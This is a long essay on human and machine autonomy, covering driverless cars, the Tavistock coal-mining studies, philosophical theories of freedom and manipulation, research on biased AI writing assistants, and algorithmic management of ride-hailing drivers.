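# The autonomy of people and of machines: socio-technical approaches and the freedom to act

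## What "autonomy" means for people and for machines, and what a socio-technical approach is

Autonomy means self-government. A person is autonomous when they run their life by their own reasons and values. Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it operates without a human directing each step. Both senses apply when a woman whose poor eyesight prevents her from driving takes a driverless car to work. Most people would call the car autonomous, and it may make her more autonomous too, since she no longer has to ask her brother for a lift.

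The woman and the car do different parts of the driving, though. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels, divides driving into strategic effort (whether, when and where to go, and by what route), tactical effort (overtaking, changing lanes, choosing a speed) and operational effort (split-second corrections of steering and braking). An automated driving system handles the tactical and operational parts, including when to change lanes, but the user normally makes the strategic decisions, as the woman does when she decides to go to work. Some driverless services also automate the route or even the destination, but for purposes that the user or a dispatching company has set.

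The standard lists "autonomous" among the terms engineers should avoid, though the public still uses it. One reason, according to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, is that such vehicles depend on communication and cooperation with outside entities. Nicols, an SAE representative, told Mobility Engineering that the word also suggests self-governance in systems that only follow a program.

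To make the trip, the woman and the car also need mapped roads, a dispatch service, a permit from the authorities and someone to charge and repair the vehicle. Socio-technical approaches study such people, devices, rules and organisations as one unit, on the view that a person's autonomy and a machine's both depend on how these parts work together.

### From cities to persons to machines

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. The philosopher Gransche writes in *Normgiving Technology?* that in antiquity it meant the right of a state to make its own laws, free of foreign rule and domestic tyranny. An individual citizen has no autonomy in this sense, because a citizen can obey or break the state's laws but cannot make them.

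Immanuel Kant moved the idea of autonomy from states to persons in the eighteenth century. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he held that a rational will is subject to the moral law only because it can regard itself as the author of that law. It acts on a maxim, a personal rule of conduct, only if the maxim could hold as a law for everyone. Kant called the opposite condition, in which the law comes from elsewhere, heteronomy. As Gransche reads the idea, people may take their rules from tradition or society and still be autonomous, because they acknowledge some of those rules as binding and could have rejected them. Later theories of the autonomous person drop much of Kant's framework but mostly keep this idea.

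Kant's use of "autonomy" was already a metaphor, since a person has no citizens inside them to legislate for. Anyone who wants to hold engineers to the word's "original" meaning when they describe machines would also have to stop applying it to people, and Gransche accepts this.

Engineers' use of "autonomous" grew out of factory work. On a conveyor belt or an early robot assembly line, designers fixed both the goal and every step towards it. Rehak (2025) explains in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that "autonomous" began as a technical label for systems with more freedom in how they reached a goal, although the goal still came from outside the system. Rehak therefore prefers the term "automated driving" to "autonomous driving", as SAE does.

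Gransche illustrates the gap between human and machine autonomy by imagining a car that is autonomous in Kant's full sense. If told to drive to Munich, it could refuse because it preferred to stay put and rev its engine, and nobody would have a use for it. His test for autonomy is whether a being can judge that a rule is valid and applies to everyone, including itself, and still decide to make an exception in the moment. Gransche denies that any robot can do this. A machine would not pass just by departing from its instructions. It would also have to recognise the rule as binding on it.

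### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers also distinguish between kinds of machine. Bächle, in *The age of machine autonomy?*, sets out three grades, following the defence analyst Paul Scharre. An automatic system reacts to a simple threshold, as a smoke alarm does. An automated system follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance, such as a washing machine that adjusts the water to the load. An autonomous system can find patterns in data that are new to it and adapt to situations its designers did not work out step by step. The software in a driverless car, for example, has to identify a cyclist it has never encountered before, on a street where roadworks went up that morning.

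These borders vary with the definition used. Bächle's account ties autonomy to machine learning, but other engineers require less. In one definition that Gransche quotes, from work on planning drone missions, a system counts as autonomous if it can select among several possible sequences of action to reach its goals. A program with no learning component could do that. At the other extreme, a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory attributed "free will" to autonomous systems, which Gransche takes to be either a figure of speech or a confusion with the human case. In the more sober definitions, the system settles its course of action while running, based on the conditions it meets and without human intervention. That is sufficient as a working definition, though it doesn't specify who chose the goal.

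### The coal face

The term "socio-technical" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a social research centre in London, was training six fellows for fieldwork in industry. One of them, a former miner named Ken Bamforth, went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and returned with news of an unusual way of organising labour in a new seam, the Haighmoor. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) describes what he and Bamforth found when they went to see it.

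Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Machines made it possible to work one long continuous face, the "longwall". To suit this method, managers broke the cycle into single tasks with one man to each, spread the men across shifts, and handed coordination to supervisors, who came to rely on coercion. In the newly nationalised industry, productivity lagged behind investment in machines, disputes were frequent and absence averaged 20%. At the Haighmoor, better control of the roof allowed shorter faces, and the miners, with their union's support, proposed to staff these with groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absence there was low, accidents were rare and output was high.

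The regional coal board did not want the news to spread. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper, which dealt with conventional longwall working. It argued that self-regulating groups might suit short faces but could never run a longwall.

Later work in the Durham coalfield tested that claim. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall workings at neighbouring pits in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and jobs. Cuttermen undercut the coal, fillers on the next shift shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and pullers then moved the conveyor forward. In the "conventional" working, 38 men formed 14 separate groups, and each group was paid for its own task. Cuttermen, paid by the yard, left awkward coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, paid by the ton, gave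 little thought to how their props would hinder the pullers. Nobody complained much, because the extra work brought extra pay. In the "composite" working, 41 men formed a single group, shared one wage equally and organized their own rotation among tasks and shifts.

| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
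| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The manager of the composite pit remarked, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

This is one pair of workings, and Trist and colleagues claim only to have established the direction of the effect. The output figures also rest on estimates of what each face could yield, since the seam was not equally thick at both. The two workings differed in how the men were paid as well as in how they divided the work, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The researchers also compared two composite workings under the same pay agreement, in one of which the men tended to stick to a single main task. That working recovered 2 to 3 percentage points less of the available coal and lost 10% of shifts to absence, against 8% at the other. These two workings differed less in organisation,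 so a smaller gap would be expected, but it is also consistent with pay having accounted for a good deal of the difference in the first comparison.

Either way, the board was wrong about longwalls. The same machinery could support two quite different organisations, so managers did not have to choose the one they did. Trist and his colleagues concluded that a workplace's performance and people's satisfaction in it depend on the fit between the people and the equipment they use. A system in which people use equipment to carry out tasks for some purpose is a socio-technical system. Designers who settle the technology first and then fit people around it design only half of the system and leave the rest to chance.

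The researchers called what the composite teams had "responsible autonomy". The teams governed themselves as groups, and their autonomy depended on a shared wage, men with several skills each, and an agreement that took management and union a year to negotiate. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that miners' control over their work outlasted several new machines and payment systems, and ended only when full automation arrived together with surveillance that let managers see everything.

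The term was soon applied beyond mines. Trist himself used it at three scales, from the work group through the whole organisation to society at large, where he counted media and buildings as socio-technical phenomena. His colleague Fred Emery proposed limiting it to institutions that depend directly on material equipment for what they produce. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) follows its use in the introduction of computer systems. Researchers in science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other, use the term more loosely than Emery proposed, applying it to power grids, traffic and online platforms as well as workplaces. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) recounts a similar broadening in the driving standard, which began as a technical vocabulary and grew over ten years to include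 the roles of the humans involved.

### Two readings of autonomy

Bächle sorts most debates about autonomy into two readings. The first treats autonomy as an essence, a property that some beings have by nature, usually because they reason and have free will. People who read it this way tend to say that machines lack it. They can still worry that machines undermine human autonomy, because someone who picks from options that software has preselected may no longer be making their own decision.

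The other reading treats autonomy as a quality that exists only within relations. People need language, bodies and institutions to govern themselves. Laws protect everyone's self-government by restricting what each person may do. Computer systems need programmers, networks and electricity. The computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and his co-authors identify two everyday meanings of "autonomous", self-sufficiency and self-direction, and observe that nothing has either completely. Bächle adopts both points and concludes that autonomy belongs to the system of relations, not to the human or the computer alone.

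That conclusion goes further than the argument justifies. The composite miners needed a shared wage and a rotation scheme to run their own working day, but they still ran it themselves, just as a swimmer needs water but does the swimming. This objection leaves intact the more modest claim that autonomy needs supports, and that nobody can tell how much autonomy a person or a machine has without examining those supports. The coal studies back this claim, and most socio-technical research doesn't need a stronger one.

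The relational reading does not have to put people and machines on the same level. Gransche also calls autonomy relational, because it always depends on other autonomous beings and on circumstances, but he regards machine autonomy as a different thing under the same name. Bächle and Bösel make a similar contrast in *Infrastrukturen der Autonomie*, a report on a 2021 workshop about the conditions of autonomy. In their view, machines become "autonomous" largely through automation, whereas people become autonomous by interrupting their habits and routines when they see a reason to.

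The socio-technical approach is compatible with a sharp distinction between people and machines. Trist described the core of a socio-technical system as the relation between a human part and a nonhuman part, and wanted designers to treat the worker as a complement to the machine instead of an extension of it. That advice would make no sense if the two were interchangeable. Some later theorists do describe humans and devices in a single vocabulary, but that is a further step that needs its own defence. Technology also matters in the socio-technical approach. At Haighmoor, better roof control made possible the short coalfaces on which the miners organised their work.

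Agency differs from autonomy in that it is the capacity to make a difference to what happens. Rehak defines agency more narrowly, requiring an intention of one's own, a grasp of the situation, a conscious decision and responsibility for the result, and he therefore denies it to computer systems. The broader sense is more useful for describing arrangements in which many things contribute to an outcome, and some theorists divide it into levels to mark the differences. A person or thing can have agency in this sense without much autonomy. A cutterman on the conventional face could spoil a filler's whole shift by leaving coal behind, although he had little say over how the work was divided. On the woman's commute, the car's software and the crew that has closed a lane for repairs both affect whether she arrives on time, but neither necessarily follows rules of its own making.

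## Personal autonomy and freedom to act

Freedom to act is the range of things a person can actually do, given the obstacles, the means available and the power of other people. It differs from personal autonomy, or self-government, and someone can have one without much of the other. A prisoner may know what she values but be unable to act on it, and a rich man who could do almost anything may simply follow his whims.

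In everyday speech, people don't distinguish four kinds of freedom: having options, being unhindered in what one tries to do, being moved by desires one endorses, and not being at another person's mercy. Philosophers have devised cases in which a person has some of these and lacks others. These cases matter for technology because a device can change one of the four without changing the others.

### Four things people call freedom

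John Locke gave the oldest of these cases in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has been longing to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke holds that he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he preferred to. Locke defines liberty as the power to do something or refrain from it, according to what one's mind prefers. He also describes a prisoner whose chains are off and whose doors are open, but who stays in his cell because the night is dark or he has no other lodging. This prisoner is free even though he too stays where he is.

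The man in the locked room is unhindered in everything he is trying to do, but he lacks the option to leave. If freedom meant only being unhindered in this way, a jailer could free his prisoners by getting them to like their cells. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) called the kind of freedom the man lacks "negative". It is roughly a matter of which options are open to a person, whether or not they try to take them. An option can also be missing when nobody has blocked it. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) point out that people who cannot afford a book are in no position to decide whether to read it.

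The absence of external obstacles is not enough to make a person free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver choosing her route with no traffic, diversions or roadblocks to stop her going another way. She seems completely free until we learn that she is addicted to cigarettes and desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes. She seems to lack Berlin's "positive" freedom, which is being master of one's own life.

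Harry Frankfurt tried to say exactly what is missing in such cases. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have certain desires. A person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act. When someone wants a particular desire to be their will, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He illustrates it with three drug addicts who all have the same irresistible craving:

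- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants his wish to abstain to win, and the craving defeats him every time.
- The "wanton" addict has no view about which of his desires should win. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt puts animals and very young children in the same class.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving faded, he would take steps to renew it.

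The unwilling addict takes the drug against his will, even though the craving is his own. The willing addict, like Locke's man, could not do otherwise and does not mind. Frankfurt agrees that this addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him to take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. But he holds that the addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it. Locke and Frankfurt need not disagree, because Locke was asking what a person has the power to do, while Frankfurt was asking whether the person endorses what they do.

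Philip Pettit counts the slave of a kindly master as unfree, even if the slave has options, meets no hindrance and endorses the way he lives. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) draws on the Roman idea that a free person can choose as they wish in a standard range of matters, under the law's protection and regardless of what others want. The slave lacks this protection, however much latitude his master gives him. Pettit calls this condition domination because, as he told Persuasion, the Romans thought that having a boss, a *dominus*, made a person unfree.

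A defender of Berlin's view could reply that the slave is worse off only because his options are insecure, since his master might change his mind. But even if the master were so reliable that this danger was negligible, the slave would still do everything with his permission. Niko Kolodny argues that the real complaint is about being another person's inferior, and that republicans like Pettit are wrong to put it in terms of freedom. Whether the complaint is about freedom or inferiority, the slave lacks something that counting his options would not reveal.

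### Endorsing one's own desires

Frankfurt's example of the addicts suggests that people are autonomous when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea but emphasized the capacity to reflect critically on first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order values. Neither philosopher restricts what an autonomous person may want.

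Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in *Free Agency* (1975). Second-order volitions are only desires, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority. When the unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, he adds another desire to the conflict. He could be as indifferent to that second-order desire as the wanton is to his craving. If it gets its authority from a third-order desire, that one needs a fourth-order desire, and so on without end.

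Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can identify with a desire "decisively", after which no further question arises about whether they want to want it. Watson found this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to continue the questioning. He added that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, which makes the hierarchy of desires unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction", meaning that a person feels no restlessness or resistance towards the motive that moves them. This stops the regress, since an absence of resistance is not a further desire that needs backing. However, people can also stop resisting because they are worn out or resigned.

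Watson instead distinguished wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would, when calm and not deceiving themselves, say make for a good and defensible life. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it when he sees no reason to stay married. This aversion is not one of his values, so if he stays married because of it, he acts unfreely. Watson thinks values have an authority that desires lack because a person can reject one value only from the standpoint of others, and so cannot step back from all of them at once. Sarah Buss has argued that all theories based on endorsement face a vicious regress. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Watson's version against her.

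### Where the desire came from

Even if the regress can be stopped, endorsement theories have trouble with people whose endorsement results from someone else's efforts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on a strict version, an addict who has no objection to his addiction is autonomous, however he came to have that attitude. Frankfurt accepted something close to this. He wrote that if another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment.

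John Christman thinks a person's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) sets out his two conditions for autonomy, competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to form and carry out intentions that express one's basic values, and to reflect critically on those values. Authenticity means that the person would not feel alienated from their values if they reflected on them at length. A person is alienated from a value when they cannot fit it into an acceptable story of their own life. The imagined reflection must take into account how the person acquired the value, hold up in a range of conditions, and be free of distorting influences.

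An example from Rubel and colleagues shows the difference this makes. An employer finds an employee so useful in her present job that he keeps promoting equally qualified colleagues over her. She comes to think that management would not suit her anyway, since the hours are long and she would have to work with strangers. On Frankfurt's account, she counts as autonomous if she wants to be moved by this preference. Christman's account also requires that she could still accept the preference as her own after thinking through how she came to have it, so it is not authentic if she would feel cheated.

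Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats these as two responses to the regress. Frankfurt looks for a stopping point in the structure of a person's desires, while Dworkin and Christman rely on the procedure by which the person reflects.

An upbringing can shape how people reflect as well as what they value, which is a difficulty for Christman. A daughter who learned from infancy that women should obey might reflect for years and never feel alienated from that belief. Christman can say that her upbringing distorted her reflection, but he then has to explain why an ordinary education does not count as a distortion too, since nobody chooses either. The encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy notes that accounts are incomplete when they simply stipulate which influences interfere with autonomy.

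One reply is that an influence undermines autonomy when it leaves people unable to recognise or act on good reasons. This "reasons-responsive" view explains why indoctrination is worse than schooling, at least when the schooling teaches people to question what they hear. But it requires a judgement about which reasons are good, and the daughter and her critics may disagree about that. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) describes the underlying choice, which is whether autonomous people may hold any values they accept for themselves or must be able to correct their values by some objective standard.

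### Relational accounts

Other philosophers think the daughter's problem lies in her relations with other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminists used the term "relational autonomy" for accounts that do not treat the self as isolated from others. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of these accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000).

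The accounts agree that autonomy depends on social relations but differ about how. The mildest is the causal claim that children need care, language and encouragement to become adults who can govern themselves. Hardly anyone denies this, and Christman builds a person's social history into his theory. A bolder claim is that autonomy partly consists in certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect and trust in one's judgement, which other people can destroy. Mackenzie's later work includes this idea as "self-authorisation", which requires people to regard themselves as entitled to run their own lives and answerable for how they do it, and others to recognise them as such. Marina Oshana goes further and makes autonomy depend on a person's actual circumstances, including their standing among other people and the options open to them.

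Rubel and colleagues imagine a woman, Bari, who has no money, lives in an isolated community and must care for her relatives, cook for the family and obey her husband. She has a lot of freedom in how she does these things. They describe her as locally autonomous, because she makes many of the day's decisions, but not globally autonomous, because she has little say over the shape of her life. They say this holds whether the community enforces its expectations strictly or Bari has come to share them.

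Critics charge that relational accounts dictate which lives count as autonomous. Suppose Bari has thought about her life for years and, for religious reasons, wants it as it is. A philosopher who denies that she is autonomous seems to be rejecting her values in the name of her freedom. The verdict may also encourage others to make decisions for her. Berlin warned of this when he observed that rulers had used the ideal of positive freedom to control people. A similar problem arises in engineering. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke et al., 2025) reports the criticism that many devices for disabled people aim to make them live as much like non-disabled people as possible, even when they have developed their own ways of being independent.

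Relational theorists can answer by looking at Bari's standing instead of the content of her life. They can ask whether she takes her own judgement seriously, and whether she could refuse her husband something, or leave. A nun who obeys her superior could pass this test, and so could Bari. This seems right, although a theorist who asks only about Bari's self-respect and self-trust ends up fairly close to Christman's view. Whether she could leave is a question about her freedom to act, and we can answer it without judging her mind.

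The worry about paternalism has a separate answer. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that people's right to respect for their autonomy rests on their capacity or potential for self-government, not on how autonomous their lives now are. Otherwise, people kept from leading autonomous lives by discrimination would lack this right, so the discrimination could not have violated it. On this view, concluding that Bari's community has denied her autonomy does not by itself entitle anyone to make her choices for her.

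In *Autonomy: An Essay on the Life Well-Lived* (2021), Beate Rössler defends a more forgiving view of autonomy, as an ideal that people live up to only imperfectly. She looks for obstacles to it both in people, who deceive themselves and are often of two minds, and in their social and political conditions. Her view makes it easier to say that an arrangement has reduced someone's autonomy without saying that they have none.

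### Agency, authenticity and the socio-technical basis

Writers on AI have had to make these theories usable for designers and regulators. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. People have authenticity when their beliefs, values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. They have agency when they can act on those beliefs and values and have meaningful options, which requires more than being able to affect what happens. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction and found that researchers often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably and seldom defined either.

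Prunkl argues that the two dimensions, authenticity and agency, call for different remedies. Protecting voters from online manipulation has little in common with ensuring that the passenger in a driverless car has authority over what it does. Deception also threatens authenticity. Agency suffers when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, or when people hand over so many decisions that they lose the competence to make them. Applying Christman's test for authenticity, Prunkl concludes that researchers cannot tell whether a system manipulates its users just by watching what they do, and must find out whether users endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect.

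The division between agency and authenticity is useful but imperfect. Losing options can change what people want, as when the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that he never wanted them. Prunkl lists this under authenticity, though the remedy may be to restore the options. The kindly master's slave can have both meaningful options and authentic desires, so a regulator who checked only for agency and authenticity could miss what is wrong with his position.

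Laitinen and Sahlgren use a longer list, in which autonomy involves a person's capacities, the duties these create for others, respect from other people, self-respect, and the actual exercise of self-government. All of this depends on what they call the socio-technical basis of autonomy, meaning the material, economic, legal, cultural and informational resources that people need to govern themselves. For example, nobody can choose between a career in opera and one in football in a society that has neither. Like the composite miners' shared wage, these resources are preconditions of autonomy, not parts of it.

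They call the basis socio-technical because technology increasingly shapes how people get these resources, and because the resources depend on one another. Someone who needs a loan, for example, may also need to know how a bank's software assessed them. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that an AI system ought not to obstruct people's autonomy in the same sense that a clock ought to show the right time. A slow clock has done nothing wrong, and likewise the duty to ensure that AI systems don't obstruct autonomy falls on designers, sellers, users and legislators, not on the software.

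### The driver who always follows the app

A man who follows his navigation app on every journey still decides whether, when and where to go, but he lets the app choose the route. He is glad to, because he used to get lost and arrive in a bad temper. Has he lost any freedom or autonomy?

Nothing stops him from going where he wants, so he is unhindered. It is less clear what options he has. Locke would ask whether he could take another road and still arrive, if he preferred to. If he could not find his way when his phone was dead, he is a little like the man in the locked room, who stays willingly and never tries the door. But he used to get lost, so the app may have let him reach more places. To settle this, we would need to know where he could get to before he had the app, and where he can get to now with and without it.

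For Pettit, the freedom of someone following a navigation app depends on who controls the route. The company behind the app could send users past a shop that pays it to do so, and they would probably never know. The company's power over them depends on whether the law restrains it and how easily they could switch to a rival or a paper map. That power is slight compared with a slave owner's, but in Pettit's tradition any degree of domination takes away some freedom.

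On Frankfurt's account, the man loses no autonomy if he wants to be the sort of driver who follows the app. Even if he could no longer break the habit, he would be like the willing addict. But being glad to follow the app does not show that he wants to be that sort of driver. He may never have thought about it, and the wanton addict may also enjoy his drug. For Dworkin, the driver's autonomy depends on whether he can reconsider the habit and change it. Watson's account focuses on what he values. If he believes, when he thinks about it calmly, that people should know their own town, but follows the app out of laziness, he has lost a little autonomy even if he enjoys the drive.

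Christman's test requires knowing how the man acquired the habit. He may have compared several ways of getting about and chosen this one, or the phone's maker may have set the app to open whenever he started the car, and he never got round to changing it. Many drivers would not mind learning this, and if he would not mind either, the habit is authentic. Prunkl's argument implies that no record of his journeys could show whether the habit is authentic, so someone would have to ask him.

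A reasons-responsive theorist would look at how the driver responds when the app directs him down a flooded lane. If he stops and turns round, he has been using his judgement all along and had no earlier reason to overrule the app. If he drives into the water, he has stopped governing that part of his conduct, even if he is glad to follow directions. Incompatibilism, an older position, holds that nobody is autonomous if causes beyond their control fully determine what they do, so on that view the app makes no difference to whether he is autonomous.

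Relational accounts focus on the people around him. He may rely on the app because his family has mocked his sense of direction for so long that he no longer trusts himself. In that case he has lost some autonomy, but more because of the mockery than the app. Or he may be a delivery driver whose employer penalises detours. He would take the same turns as a private motorist, perhaps just as gladly, but on Oshana's account he would have less autonomy at work than a motorist who could ignore the app without penalty.

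Laitinen and Sahlgren are not very worried about such cases. They hold that delegating a task can itself be an autonomous act, as long as nobody has coerced or manipulated the person into it, and that it may free time for things that matter more. Following the philosopher John Danaher, they would ask how much the lost skill matters in the driver's life and whether the loss spreads to other skills. Losing the ability to read a map is probably minor for a commuter but would be serious for a mountain rescuer.

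They also ask whether people who want to live without a technology still have a real chance to. Suppose that nearly everyone in the driver's town uses an app, and the council stops replacing the road signs. The driver's desires, history and confidence in himself haven't changed, and he may not notice the missing signs. But it has become harder for him to get about without his phone, and harder still for a neighbour who never wanted the app.

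## How technologies widen and narrow what people can do

When a council stops replacing its road signs, people without a phone lose a way to navigate, though nobody has forbidden them anything. Technologies can also give people new things to do, make existing activities easier, or make people much more likely to choose one option without removing the others.

### Options, costs and scripts

Most simply, a technology can add or remove an option. A lift lets someone in a wheelchair reach the upper floors of a library. A car park that swaps its coin meter for an app shuts out drivers without a smartphone. How much such a change matters depends on which option it affects, not just on how many options people have. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor: restricting someone's religion is a serious matter, whereas a red light hardly violates their autonomy.

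A technology can also make an existing option cheaper, faster or easier to use, or do the opposite. Kenyans who worked in the city could already send cash home with a bus driver or a friend, but this was slow and risky. From 2007 a service called M-Pesa let them do it by text message. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, compared households by how many M-Pesa agents had opened near them, and estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. The estimate assumes that agents did not choose places where people were going to get richer anyway. Companies can also use technology to make an option harder to use, for instance by letting customers subscribe with one click but cancel only by telephone.

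Other devices steer people through their physical design. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich introduced the term "script" in 1992 for the actions that a device's design invites, requires or rules out. Her colleague Bruno Latour gave the example of a hotel manager whose guests keep taking their room keys away with them. Asking them to hand the keys in has little effect, so the manager attaches a heavy metal weight to each one. Guests now return their keys to be rid of the weight, whether or not they care what the manager wants.

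Latour also pointed out that a speed bump usually slows drivers more effectively than a stop sign. In *Comparing scripts and scripting comparisons*, Gläser, Guagnin and colleagues (2017) complain that researchers have described many such devices without a common way of comparing them. They suggest treating technology as one of three channels through which people influence each other. For example, a headteacher who wants cars to slow down outside the school could stand in the road and ask, get the council to set a speed limit, or have a bump built. In this account, a script is a way for designers to influence users, so researchers need not attribute intentions to the bump itself. They deliberately leave out how technologies enhance what people can do and the creative uses people find for them.

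Scripts can also have effects their designers did not want. Akrich studied a solar lighting kit for developing countries. Its makers used non-standard plugs to keep users from damaging it by tampering, but the plugs also made it hard for users to repair the kit with parts from a local shop.

### Defaults, rankings and hypernudges

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. When employers enrol new staff in a pension unless they opt out, many more save than when they have to sign up, although the choice is the same and opting out or signing up takes one form. Ranking works similarly. A traveller can book any of the 400 hotels on a website, but few people look beyond the first page or two, so whoever orders the list has a lot of influence over which hotel they choose.

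Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for an arrangement that changes behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. They defend nudging partly by arguing that it is often unavoidable, since a pension form must have some default and a list must have some order. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a neutral form, but it does not justify every default an employer or website might choose.

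A canteen that puts fruit at eye level gives everyone the same fixed nudge. Karen Yeung (2017) argued in *"Hypernudge"* that software makes more powerful nudges possible. Software can arrange the options for one person, record how they respond and rearrange the options immediately, while also drawing on data about everybody else. A navigation app does this when it reroutes a driver because other people's phones have slowed down ahead.

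Constant adjustment makes the app better than a paper map for the driver, so a hypernudge does not necessarily work against the person it steers. Yeung is concerned about the power it gives to whoever runs the system. The company can find out what works on each user, while users see only their own screens and cannot easily tell that other people's look different. She also doubts that asking users for consent solves the problem, because people rarely read or understand what they are agreeing to.

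### Where influence becomes manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Rössler and Helen Nissenbaum tried to say when such influence is wrong. They distinguished manipulation from persuasion, which offers someone reasons, and from coercion, which leaves someone no acceptable alternative. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening and make up their own minds, even if the coerced person has little to decide. A manipulator influences someone's decision covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they think or feel. On this view, an employer who explains the pension default to new staff is not manipulating them, but a shopping site that detects when a customer is tired and saves its offers for that moment probably is.

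It is harder to say whether writing assistants widen or narrow what people can do. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations favouring one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those without. Their opinions in a survey after the task also leaned that way, though by less. Most of them had not noticed that the suggestions were slanted.

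Some participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, but that would not explain why their survey answers also changed. They may also have learned arguments they had not thought of. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, on topics such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. They moved less when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so something about writing with the assistant must have added to the effect. Telling participants about the bias, whether before or after the task, did not reduce the effect. Both studies measured opinions soon after a single task, so they do not show how long the change lasts.

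Bias can also arise without anyone planning it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as their favourite food and festivals. An AI writing assistant saved both groups effort, but it helped the Americans more and pushed the Indian participants towards a more Western style of writing.

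If a company secretly tuned such an assistant to favour a policy, Susser and his co-authors could say that it manipulated its users, because they would see the suggestions without knowing about the slant. Their definition of manipulation requires an intention, so it does not cover the Indian writers, whom nobody was trying to influence. The definition has the most difficulty with the participants who received a warning, because the slant was no longer secret but still influenced them as much as the others.

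A defender of the definition could reply that the influence was still hidden, because a general warning doesn't help a writer notice how a particular suggestion affects a particular sentence. That is plausible, but it stretches "hidden" to cover almost any influence that people fail to resist. The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects hiddenness as the test. He thinks manipulators try to influence people without caring whether they do so by showing them good reasons. His test covers the company that warns its users and continues anyway, and the relative who openly uses guilt to get a visit. But it may also cover much ordinary advertising.

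Manipulation is often hidden, but it seems better not to define it that way. A label saying "these suggestions may be biased" is therefore not enough to protect the people who use them.

### Drivers and couriers

Algorithmic management combines all these mechanisms by using software to assign, price and rate work and to discipline workers. A driver for a ride-hailing company such as Uber can start and stop work when she likes, but the company's software determines which rides she is offered and what each one pays. It also records passengers' ratings of her and may close her account.

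Many Uber drivers value the freedom to choose their hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) used hourly records of nearly 200,000 Uber drivers in the United States to estimate the lowest pay each would accept at different times of the week. That minimum varied a lot from hour to hour, as it would for a parent whose child is sometimes ill. The researchers concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have from a less flexible arrangement. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but the finding fits the irregular hours that many drivers work around other commitments.

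But the finding is about flexible hours and provides little evidence about the rest of the arrangement. A company could let drivers choose their hours and still have a person decide whether to dismiss them. The same machinery can support more than one way of organising work, as the coal board found with longwall mining.

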